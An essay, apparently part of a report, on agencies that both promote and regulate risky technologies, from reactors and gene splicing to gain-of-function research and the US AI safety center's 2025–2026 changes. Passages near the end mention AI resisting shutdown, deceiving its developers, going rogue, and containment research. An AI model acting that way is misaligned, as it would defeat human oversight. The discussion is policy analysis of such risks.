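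Experience will not soon show whether these changes are safe. If the new rules doubled the risk of a core melt from the 1974 estimate, which is probably too high for modern plants, a fleet of 100 reactors would still have an 89 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 94 percent under the old rules. A decade without a core melt would therefore be weak evidence that the changes were safe, so people have to judge them by the quality of the NRC's reasons.

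### The funder writes the rules for gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and to grow it in bacteria. Some feared that an ordinary gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments and asked NIH to write rules. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss what the rules should be.

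NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They sorted experiments by estimated danger and matched each group with precautions, from an ordinary workbench up to the sealed laboratories used for the deadliest viruses. For some work, they also required weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and they banned a few things, such as releasing engineered organisms on purpose. NIH was the main funder of the research and did some of it in its own laboratories. Its power came from its grants, which an institution could lose by breaking the rules. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

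The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also intervened. In July 1976 it halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study the matter. It let the work resume seven months later with a few extra safeguards. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a separation like that of 1974, with control given to a separate federal commission. Scientists lobbied hard against it, and Congress passed no law on the subject, which left the funder in charge.

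The precaution levels were guesses, and two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, set out to test them. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that a tiny amount leaves a trace in the blood. They put its DNA into weakened laboratory bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and looked for signs of infection. The guidelines required them to work in a maximum-containment laboratory, which delayed the experiment until 1978. Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected, so exposure through the bacteria was far less dangerous than exposure to the virus itself.

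The results, published in *Science* in March 1979, were not entirely reassuring, because some preparations with two joined copies of the viral DNA infected mice when injected. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that year that NIH had given too little attention to this new way for a virus to spread. NIH had begun relaxing the guidelines in December 1978, before the papers appeared, partly because a 1977 workshop had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium could not become an epidemic pathogen. By 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. That year NIH's advisers considered making the guidelines voluntary but decided to keep them binding.

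Biologists often cite this history as a success, and the case is strong. NIH started with strict rules, tested the danger, published what it found and then relaxed the rules. It revised them several times in six years, far more often than Congress usually revises a statute. The people who judged the experiments understood them, and laboratory workers had good reason to care about the danger because they would have caught any disease first. In 1982 the government approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and no known epidemic has come from this work in the fifty years since the guidelines appeared.

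The lack of an epidemic is weaker evidence for NIH's approach than the process it followed, because any arrangement would have looked successful if the danger was small from the start. NIH officials asked a question that might have embarrassed their own program and arranged an experiment that could have given an unwelcome answer. But in 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor test of engineered bacteria because NIH had approved it without properly considering the environmental effects.

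NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all biohazards in the laboratories of institutions that NIH supports. Under the current system, committees at each institution review experiments and report serious accidents to NIH within thirty days, and the public can request the reports (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, NIH's authority would still come from a condition attached to its grants.

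### When the experiment is itself the danger

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild.

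Nobody could test this danger as Rowe and Martin had tested theirs, because releasing the virus among people would itself be the catastrophe. Experts had to estimate the risk instead, and their estimates differed even more than those of the AEC's contractors. In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Fouchier answered that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident that started an outbreak should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used general records of laboratory infections, while Fouchier had multiplied together the reductions in risk he expected from each of his safeguards. That method badly understates the risk when one mistake defeats several safeguards at once, as the AEC had learned with reactors.

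In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House, rather than NIH, paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH decided which projects the pause covered, and soon exempted some.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, began requiring a panel to review such projects before NIH could fund them. But NIH staff chose which projects to send to the panel, and NIH made the final decision on funding. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The department did not publish the names of the panel's members or the panel's reasoning.

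A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group working with a laboratory in Wuhan, shows how much depended on those referrals. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the group's work on bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. They accepted that it did not, on condition that the group report any engineered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH said the group had failed to report promptly when one made mice sicker. NIH also said the viruses were too distantly related to the cause of COVID-19 to have become it. Even so, NIH officials had excluded the project from review based on their reading of a definition, and they relied on the grant recipient to tell them if they were wrong.

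The government published a broader policy in May 2024. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days, cut off money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the order targeted changes that make a pathogen more harmful. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from the federal health-preparedness office (ASPR), dates the replacement's approval to July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

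The new policy bans federal money for the work instead of only reviewing it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, lists seven forbidden categories, including experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and work on mirror life. The ban on mirror life came less than two years after 38 scientists warned about such organisms, and before anyone had made one. Officials can also no longer exempt an experiment just because its germ is not on a fixed list.

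Even scientists who want stricter rules have doubts about the policy. Lipsitch told Huxiu's source that it could be both too loose and too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would scare researchers away from infectious disease altogether. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The suspensions may be side effects of a cautious rule, or signs that the people who wrote it could not tell which experiments were dangerous.

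### A board with a veto

The 2026 policy moves part of the judgment from the funder to a federal board. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the board will review proposals that may involve the banned research and give the funding agency a recommendation. The agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November 2026. If researchers identify their own risky projects honestly, the board can stop NIH staff from quietly deciding that a project needs no outside review. Like the 2017 panel, however, its role is advisory.

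Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would go further by requiring agencies to get approval from an independent board before funding high-risk work, a power similar to the NRC's over reactors. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Like the 2026 policy, it would not cover privately funded research, although officials have promised to explore rules for that work. The board would also face the problem that the NRC's critics describe, because its members would be blamed for a pandemic but receive little blame for a vaccine that was never developed.

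The reactor and pathogen programs differed most in how they answered four practical questions.

| | AEC: reactors | NIH: recombinant DNA | NIH: enhanced pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the risk? | AEC staff, contractors and an expert committee | NIH and its advisers | NIH staff, then a department panel for a few projects; a federal board under the 2026 policy |
| Who could stop work? | The AEC; courts mostly deferred to it | NIH, by withholding money; a city council and a judge each did so once | NIH or the White House, by withholding money |
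| What did the public see? | The 1957 estimate, but not the worse update until 1973 | The rules, the debate and the test results | The rules, but not the panel's members or reasons |
| What forced change? | Lawsuits, staff dissent, rival agencies and energy politics | The scientists' own warning, then evidence | Laboratory accidents, a pandemic and presidential orders |

The promoter judged the risk in all three cases, so that cannot explain why recombinant DNA went better. One explanation is that NIH had less to lose. Civilian nuclear power was a main reason the AEC existed, and by 1972 utilities had committed billions of dollars to plants. Recombinant DNA was one of many methods NIH supported for studying disease, and if it had been found dangerous, NIH would have redirected grants without any threat to the agency itself. Laboratories could also add precautions in weeks, while a utility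 might have to rebuild a plant.

This explanation works less well for enhanced pathogens, which were an even smaller part of NIH's work. The important differences from recombinant DNA were that nobody could safely run the decisive test and that the reviewers worked in private. Scholars have since compared many agencies with several missions to see when combining missions fails, but the NIH cases already show that one agency, with the same kind of power, can handle one danger well and another badly.

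In 2026 the same administration is moving the two fields in opposite directions. It wants the nuclear regulator to help the industry grow and to rely more on the Energy Department's reactor tests, but it wants a board to check the judgment of those who fund pathogen research. Each change responds to the most recent complaint in its field, which was delay for nuclear reactors and a suspected laboratory leak for pathogen research.

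## When combining promotion and risk control fails, and when it helps

NIH has a better record with recombinant DNA than with enhanced pathogens, which suggests that conflicting duties alone do not make an agency fail. Economists have a model of the other factors involved, which they developed partly from an argument about schoolteachers.

### An agent with two jobs

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom considered proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the money to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. If teaching what is tested competes for a teacher's time with teaching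 what isn't, rewarding one draws effort away from the other, and a flat salary can work better than any bonus.

An agency that both promotes a technology and guards against its dangers can measure its promotion work much more easily than its safety work, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the safety work was excellent or worthless.

A small invented example shows what can follow. Suppose an agency puts effort p into promotion and effort s into safety, and chooses both to make this total as large as possible:

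a·p + 6(p + s) − (p² + s²)/2 − g·p·s

Here a is the reward that Congress or the White House gives for each unit of promotion. The 6 is the satisfaction that staff get from each unit of either job, so they do some safety work although nobody rewards it. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. In the final term, work on one job makes the other harder if g is positive and easier if g is negative.

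The agency does best when its promotion effort is p = a + 6 − g·s and its safety effort is s = 6 − g·p, where a is the reward for promotion and g is how much each unit of effort on one job reduces the best level of effort on the other. If g = 0.5 and there is no reward for promotion, the agency puts 4 units of effort into each job. When the reward rises to 3, promotion doubles to 8 and safety falls to 2. At a reward of 6, safety work stops, even though nobody has told the staff to neglect safety and they care about it as much as before.

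With g = −0.5, the same rise in the reward from 0 to 3 increases both kinds of effort. The last two rows of the table show what happens if two agencies with the same motives take one job each.

| | Reward for promotion (a) | Promotion effort (p) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, jobs compete (g = 0.5) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One agency, jobs compete (g = 0.5) | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| One agency, jobs help each other (g = −0.5) | 0 | 12 | 12 |
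| One agency, jobs help each other (g = −0.5) | 3 | 16 | 14 |
| Two agencies, one job each | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Two agencies, one job each | 3 | 9 | 6 |

When the reward is 3, splitting the agency raises safety effort from 2 to 6 if the jobs compete, but lowers it from 14 to 6 if they help each other. The size of the change depends on the numbers chosen, but the sign of g determines whether the split raises or lowers safety effort.

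Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar result about separating tasks. An employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger rewards for the first worker. But their proof assumes that all the tasks compete for a worker's attention. They also conceded that employers cannot always separate tasks, such as producing goods quickly and producing them well, and that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed".

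### When safety work competes with promotion, and when it needs it

In an agency, g is positive when the two jobs draw on the same scarce resources. An engineer who spends a month looking for a flaw cannot spend that month approving designs, and a director who meets the budget committee once a year has to choose what to discuss. Favor is also scarce, and a safety official who reports a serious danger makes colleagues' work harder and may be passed over for a more senior post as a result.

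Negative values of g are likely when safety staff need what the developers have, such as test data, laboratories and people who know how the technology behaves. The US Federal Reserve makes this argument about its own role. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from it. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, answered that inspecting banks gave the Federal Reserve knowledge it needed to lend in emergencies and set monetary policy. Critics replied that its inspectors had failed to stop the investment bank Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve and added a vice chairman responsible for it.

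Combining promotion and risk control can both help and hurt the same agency. Safety staff usually need to work closely with a technology's developers to learn how dangerous it is, but stopping the technology puts them in conflict with those developers. The Atomic Energy Commission's own experts were well placed to see the weaknesses in reactors' emergency cooling, but acting fully on their doubts would have delayed plants that the Commission wanted built.

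Safety may help a country promote a technology, because buyers trust safer products, but this may do little to change incentives inside an agency. Holmstrom and Milgrom distinguished tasks that are easier for a worker to do together from tasks whose results are worth more to the employer together. Only the first kind changes incentives as in the example. The program manager still loses a month now, even if the safer product wins public trust ten years later.

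### Why agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Berkeley law professor Eric Biber applied this reasoning to the US government. He argued that agencies tend to underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if an agency isn't lazy or corrupt and wants exactly what Congress wants. Congress can't be sure of the agency's aims, so it rewards what it can see, and the agency responds to the rewards.

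His main case is the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Laws of 1960 and 1976 told it to look after wildlife, recreation and scenery as well as timber. Yet logging there reached historic highs in the 1980s. The agency could count timber, and until 2000 its planning rules required numbers for timber sales but set much vaguer standards for wildlife and wetlands. It was also slow to gather information about the spotted owl, a bird that depends on old forests, after biologists raised the alarm in the 1970s.

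An agency could in theory solve the problem by learning to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gave several reasons why it often doesn't. Measurement can be very expensive. One researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in one bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Agencies also pay less than private firms, so they attract people by offering a clear mission, and those people then defend that mission. Most of the Forest Service's recruits were foresters, whose profession taught them to manage trees for timber.

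The Forest Service case doesn't fit the theory neatly, because congressional committees and the Reagan administration pressed the agency to cut more trees, and part of its neglect came from obeying them. Biber acknowledged this but thought the agency's slowness to collect information also had internal causes.

The measurement problem is worse for catastrophic risk than for owls, because an agency can't count the pandemics its safety office prevented, however much money it spends. It can count inspections, papers or training sessions instead, but officials who do so may come to value the count more than safety.

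Biber was cautious about splitting the agency as a solution. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, and a split can give the neglected goal its own agency and profession. But he thought separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would be "just plain silly", because whoever settled their disputes would face the original problem.

Another remedy is to change the agency from within. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. By 2002 agencies were producing about 500 full studies and 50,000 shorter ones a year. They hired biologists and other specialists to write the studies. Some changed how their colleagues thought, but others ended up in offices with little influence over the main decisions. Biber found that the Act often improved details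 without burdening a project much, but rarely changed an agency's basic plans. It worked best where outsiders could sue, and the ethicists inside the genome project had no such threat to back them.

### Outside agencies as lobbyists

Congress can also leave the decision with the agency and give another agency the right to argue with it. In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied this arrangement at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams. The law required the Commission to consider the environment, but for years it concentrated on approving licenses quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to give more weight to comments from state and federal fish and wildlife agencies.

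DeShazo and Freeman found that the Commission then attached more environmental conditions to dam licenses, and that the increase was associated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. Those agencies commented in detail. Moore, Maclin and Kershner (2001), in *Testing theories of agency behavior*, analyzed 933 recommendations on 72 dams, about 13 per dam.

This is good evidence that an outside agency can make a decision-maker attend to a neglected goal without taking over the decision, but weaker evidence of how much the comments themselves achieved. DeShazo and Freeman did not analyze the possible effect of lawsuits, so fear of being sued may explain some of the new conditions. The conditions made dams less harmful, but comments may have much less influence when the right decision is to refuse the license. Biber suspected that a lobbying agency would lose influence as the stakes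 for the decision-maker rose, and noted that agencies are often reluctant to criticize one another in public.

The wildlife agencies could study the river and its fish themselves, but an agency commenting on a risky experiment with a new technology may have to rely on what the promoting agency and its grantees disclose.

A stronger version gives the outside agency something close to a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, agencies must consult federal wildlife officials about actions that might wipe out a protected species, and citizens can sue to enforce the result. The White House budget office has also reviewed new regulations since the early 1980s, checking whether their benefits justify their costs. It changed almost 90 percent of the Environmental Protection Agency rules it reviewed between 1998 and 2000. Biber concluded that the stronger version is more effective but also more burdensome,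 because it leads to lawsuits or takes up the president's time. The budget office's power depended on presidents caring about the reviews, and even then it looked closely at only a fraction of the rules.

### A comparison of 144 agencies

These cases are suggestive, but people tend to remember the agencies that failed. Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation published as a book in 2017, tested whether agencies with mixed duties do worse in general. Under President George W. Bush, the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan used the grades to compare agencies that combined regulation with other work against the rest, 144 agencies in all.

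The agencies that combined regulation with other work were less successful at reaching their goals, even after he allowed for differences in funding, political preferences and type of policy. He then tested the usual explanation, that having several goals confuses staff. Using a survey of federal employees, he measured how well people understood the connection between their own work and their agency's goals. Unclear goals explained only part of the gap.

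That result fits the two-job example, where staff understand both goals perfectly and still neglect one, but it fits other explanations equally well, such as mixed agencies having harder jobs.

The grades also have limits as evidence about danger. Budget examiners worked them out with the agencies' representatives, so they reflect goals that both sides could define. They describe an agency's overall success and do not show whether it sacrificed safety for promotion or the reverse. The "other work" also included much besides promotion, such as collecting money or managing land.

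Carrigan nevertheless argued that combining duties is sometimes better than separating them. An agency with mixed duties may perform worse than other agencies but still better than two separate agencies would at the same work. His main evidence comes from one agency whose failures Congress and the press had blamed on its design.

### The Minerals Management Service

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The rig's regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, also leased offshore tracts to oil companies and collected the money they owed the government. About a month later Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would break up the agency because its missions were "distinct and conflicting". By October 2011 the department had divided revenue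 collection, leasing and safety regulation among three separate bodies.

Carrigan thought this diagnosis was only partly right. The Interior Department had created the Service in 1982 because two older agencies, the Geological Survey and the Bureau of Land Management, had been unable to coordinate offshore work, and the Geological Survey had neglected some of its duties in favor of others.

The designers therefore kept revenue collection well away from offshore regulation, with most of the revenue staff in Colorado and much of the offshore staff in Louisiana. Carrigan examined nearly three decades of budgets and congressional hearings and concluded that the need to collect money did little to explain lax regulation. Judging an agency by a list of its duties can be misleading, because two groups a thousand miles apart may hardly affect each other.

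Leasing and safety staff, by contrast, worked closely together because their jobs depended on each other, and Carrigan accepted that this made it easier for safety to give way. But he thought the main pressure came from outside the Service, from politicians and much of the public, who wanted more domestic oil. The Service gave it to them. He traced the change through laws, budgets and opinion polls that asked Americans to choose between environmental protection and economic growth.

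In the two-job example, this pressure is a large reward for promotion, and splitting the agency completely protects safety effort from it. But the example assumes that the new safety agency is as well funded and as willing to act as the old safety staff were. If the politicians who wanted more oil also cut the safety bureau's budget or choose a timid director, the split achieves much less. In Carrigan's view, another drawback is that the split gives up the coordination the Service was created to provide.

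### How this differs from regulatory capture

Many critics had a simpler explanation, regulatory capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. President Obama spoke of a "scandalously close relationship" between the Service and the oil companies. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that some of the Service's inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies in earlier years.

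The explanations call for different remedies. If capture is the problem, the government should keep regulators away from industry money and future industry jobs. If the problem is the one Biber described, even honest staff will neglect safety, so the government should measure it, reward it or have another agency argue for it. Carrigan's account puts more of the responsibility on elected politicians and voters, and reorganizing the agency won't change them.

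Capture is hard to distinguish from Carrigan's explanation in practice. Oil companies lobby Congress as well as regulators, so pressure from Congress may originate with the industry. Carrigan's polling evidence helps a little, because it suggests that many voters also leaned toward growth. But favoring drilling in general does not mean agreeing to weak inspections of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

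### Why the comparisons cannot settle the question for catastrophes

Neither the grades nor the dam licenses concern catastrophes, which are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose ten agencies with mixed duties each have a 2 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and ten agencies with a single duty each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over the seven years of Carrigan's data, there would be an 81 percent chance that none of the twenty had a catastrophe, so the record would probably show no difference even though mixed duties doubled the danger.

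Politicians also do not assign duties to agencies at random. They may combine two jobs because the jobs are hard to do apart, as they did with offshore oil. Mixed agencies would then have harder work on average and lower grades, even if combining the jobs had helped. The bias could also run the other way, if politicians combine duties only where they expect little conflict. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that politicians sometimes design agencies to be inefficient because slow agencies are easier to control. Carrigan acknowledged that nobody can observe how the same agency would have done with its duties arranged differently.

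Comparing one agency before and after a split can also mislead, because governments tend to split agencies when something has just gone wrong. Disasters are rare, so such a split will probably look successful whether or not it helped. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), Carrigan advises resisting the urge to reorganize after a disaster.

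## What has happened to AI safety work inside innovation agencies

Disasters led to the breakup of the Minerals Management Service and to new nuclear rules after Three Mile Island. Governments have reorganized their AI safety offices several times without a disaster, usually because new politicians had taken office and disliked the word "safety". U.S. officials had taken a position on the gravest risks from AI years before any AI safety office existed.

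### What the White House decided in 2016

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that oversees the NNI, published two documents on AI. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with policy. It agreed with what it described as the consensus among industry experts, that machines with general, human-level intelligence were at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

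They argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near future whether or not the fears were justified. It should work on AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems and pay for some longer-term research. People who learned to handle the smaller problems would be better prepared for anything worse.

These officials also substituted work on present-day safety problems for work on catastrophic risk, but they argued for it openly, which NNI officials never tried to do. Their argument assumes that skills transfer, so that engineers who learn to stop a warehouse robot from cheating on its task also learn something about far more capable systems. It also assumes there will be enough time to change course if the skills don't transfer. With timing in mind, they recommended that a subcommittee watch for AI milestones and report regularly to senior officials, but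 President Obama's administration had only three months left to act on this.

The second document, a strategic plan for AI research, made safety and security one of seven priorities. It included a passage on "long-term AI safety", about systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The plan called for research on four subjects:

- systems that monitor whether their own behavior still matches what their designers wanted;
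- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods for a system to infer what its users value;
- goals that a system cannot alter when it modifies itself.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI still work on all four. But the plan gave agencies no money for them, and each agency chose its own projects, as in the NNI. The concern lasted, at least on paper. President Trump's first administration kept safety as a priority in the 2019 update, and the 2023 update referred to existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

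### The AI law of 2020

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act over Trump's veto as part of a defense bill, and it took effect on January 1, 2021. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists four purposes: keeping the United States ahead in AI research, leading the world in developing and using "trustworthy" AI (the closest the list comes to mentioning a danger), preparing workers, and coordinating civilian, military and intelligence research.

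Safety appears in two lists further down. A committee of agency officials has to write a strategic plan on seven subjects, one of which combines ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias issues. An outside committee advises on thirteen subjects, including whether the initiative is dealing adequately with such issues. Congress copied that item almost word for word from the nanotechnology law of 2003.

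Congress told the nanotechnology program to consider AI that exceeds human capacity as a societal concern, but did not copy that clause into the AI law. The AI law mentions something similar only once, where it directs the advisory committee to report on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". The AI initiative also expires after ten years, while the nanotechnology duty has no end date.

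The label "absorption without authority" fits this law well, because the law lets officials fund safety research but gives that research no influence over other research. The best evidence against the label is a separate provision that led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to publish a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Companies are free to ignore the framework, but the law did give NIST a specific job to do on risk.

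### A safety institute at the standards agency

NIST seemed a natural home for testing AI because its scientists calibrate instruments and write voluntary standards, and it does not regulate anyone. In November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that NIST would host a US AI Safety Institute. Britain announced its own at the same time. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the American institute's director. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for taking the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, became its head of AI safety.

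In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. That November and December it published the results of joint tests with the British institute on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The tests measured how much the models could help with biology and cyberattacks, and how well they could do software and AI development. Skill at AI development bears on loss of control, because a system that can do AI research might help build its own successors. The institute could report its findings to the companies but could not delay a release.

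### What changed in June 2025, and what did not

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, left a few weeks later. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreements with the institute's outside scientists. On June 3 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

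The center's new mission made it the industry's main point of contact in the government. That mission is still in force. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current wording, which has changed little except that "AI" has become "SI", for "super intelligence". The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

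The word "demonstrable" favors risks that are easier to measure, much as the preference for toxicity did in the nanotechnology program. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice make a poison, but it is much harder to measure whether a future model would resist being shut down. The mission covers "covert, malicious behavior" only in AI systems from foreign adversaries, though an American model that deceived its own developers would be at least as worrying.

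Promotion also became a higher priority for the center. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas. The first was to support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy, the second was to shape the international environment in favor of American AI, and the fourth was secure deployment.

Even so, the center changed less than its new name suggested. It had no regulatory power before or after June 2025. It stayed at NIST, its budget remained about $10 million a year, and it continued testing for biological and cyber risks. It also kept working with the same companies and added others. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. The center had renegotiated its earlier agreements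 to match the new administration's directives.

One project continued through these changes. In February 2025, while the center was still the AI Safety Institute, it agreed to work with the company Scale AI on evaluations. The result, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

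Of the four outcomes, substitution best fits the renaming, since officials replaced a wide mandate with a narrower one that is easier to measure. But this substitution differs greatly from the one in nanotechnology, where officials replaced a catastrophe (replicators) with an occupational hazard (toxicity). An office that concentrates on biological weapons is still working on a catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic is one of the worst things AI might help someone to cause. The concern that the renaming displaced, loss of control, returned in October 2026.

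### The center in 2026

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the center's new director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The story puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is also about one-ninth of what US agencies reported spending on the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials in 2010.

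In September 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Ten years earlier the White House had decided that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The word entered the center's name only because Trump thinks it is a better word for AI in general. He did add that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

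The center has also become less open. In June, Hsiao wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Congress began asking about this in August, and by November the Associated Press had reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

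That last description is too strong. After the reported instruction, the center assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and published the assessment on NIST's website. In November it asked for public comment on draft advice about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do alone. The comment period runs to February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center seems to have kept publishing its methods and its findings about Chinese models, while keeping its findings about leading American models private. A detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it, which is a good reason to withhold some findings. But that reason would also apply to the Chinese models, which anyone can download.

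In October the center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidance on AI incidents (NSA 2026). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend 2026) describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting cases in which an AI agent goes rogue. The guidance covers training and evaluation, so it applies inside the companies before a model reaches the public. A rogue agent is a case of loss of control, so the guidance is the strongest evidence against the claim that the center has replaced loss of control with misuse as its concern.

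### Testing moves toward the security agencies

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and for setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that this arrangement would let the government have a covered model for up to 30 days before selected partners received it. The order rules out any mandatory license or approval.

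NIST still has a role. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists it among the agencies that received instructions. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the new process might build on the center's existing evaluations, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But the center doesn't lead the process or set the threshold.

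This separation is partial. It moved some responsibility for a danger from an office that promotes AI to agencies that mostly don't, which is what critics of dual mandates usually want, but those agencies work in secret. The administration finished the arrangement in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. That month the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records, but it later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot check who examined a model, what the examiners found or whether anyone acted on the findings. The order also covers cyberattacks alone, so it moved only one of the center's subjects.

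Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. Critics feared that political staff would soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought the move might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because the White House has more power than NIST to act on a finding or suppress it.

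### The bill to write the center into law

The center exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it, and a future secretary could close it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill that would establish the center in law. The House Science Committee recorded a 29–0 vote to approve the bill on June 25.

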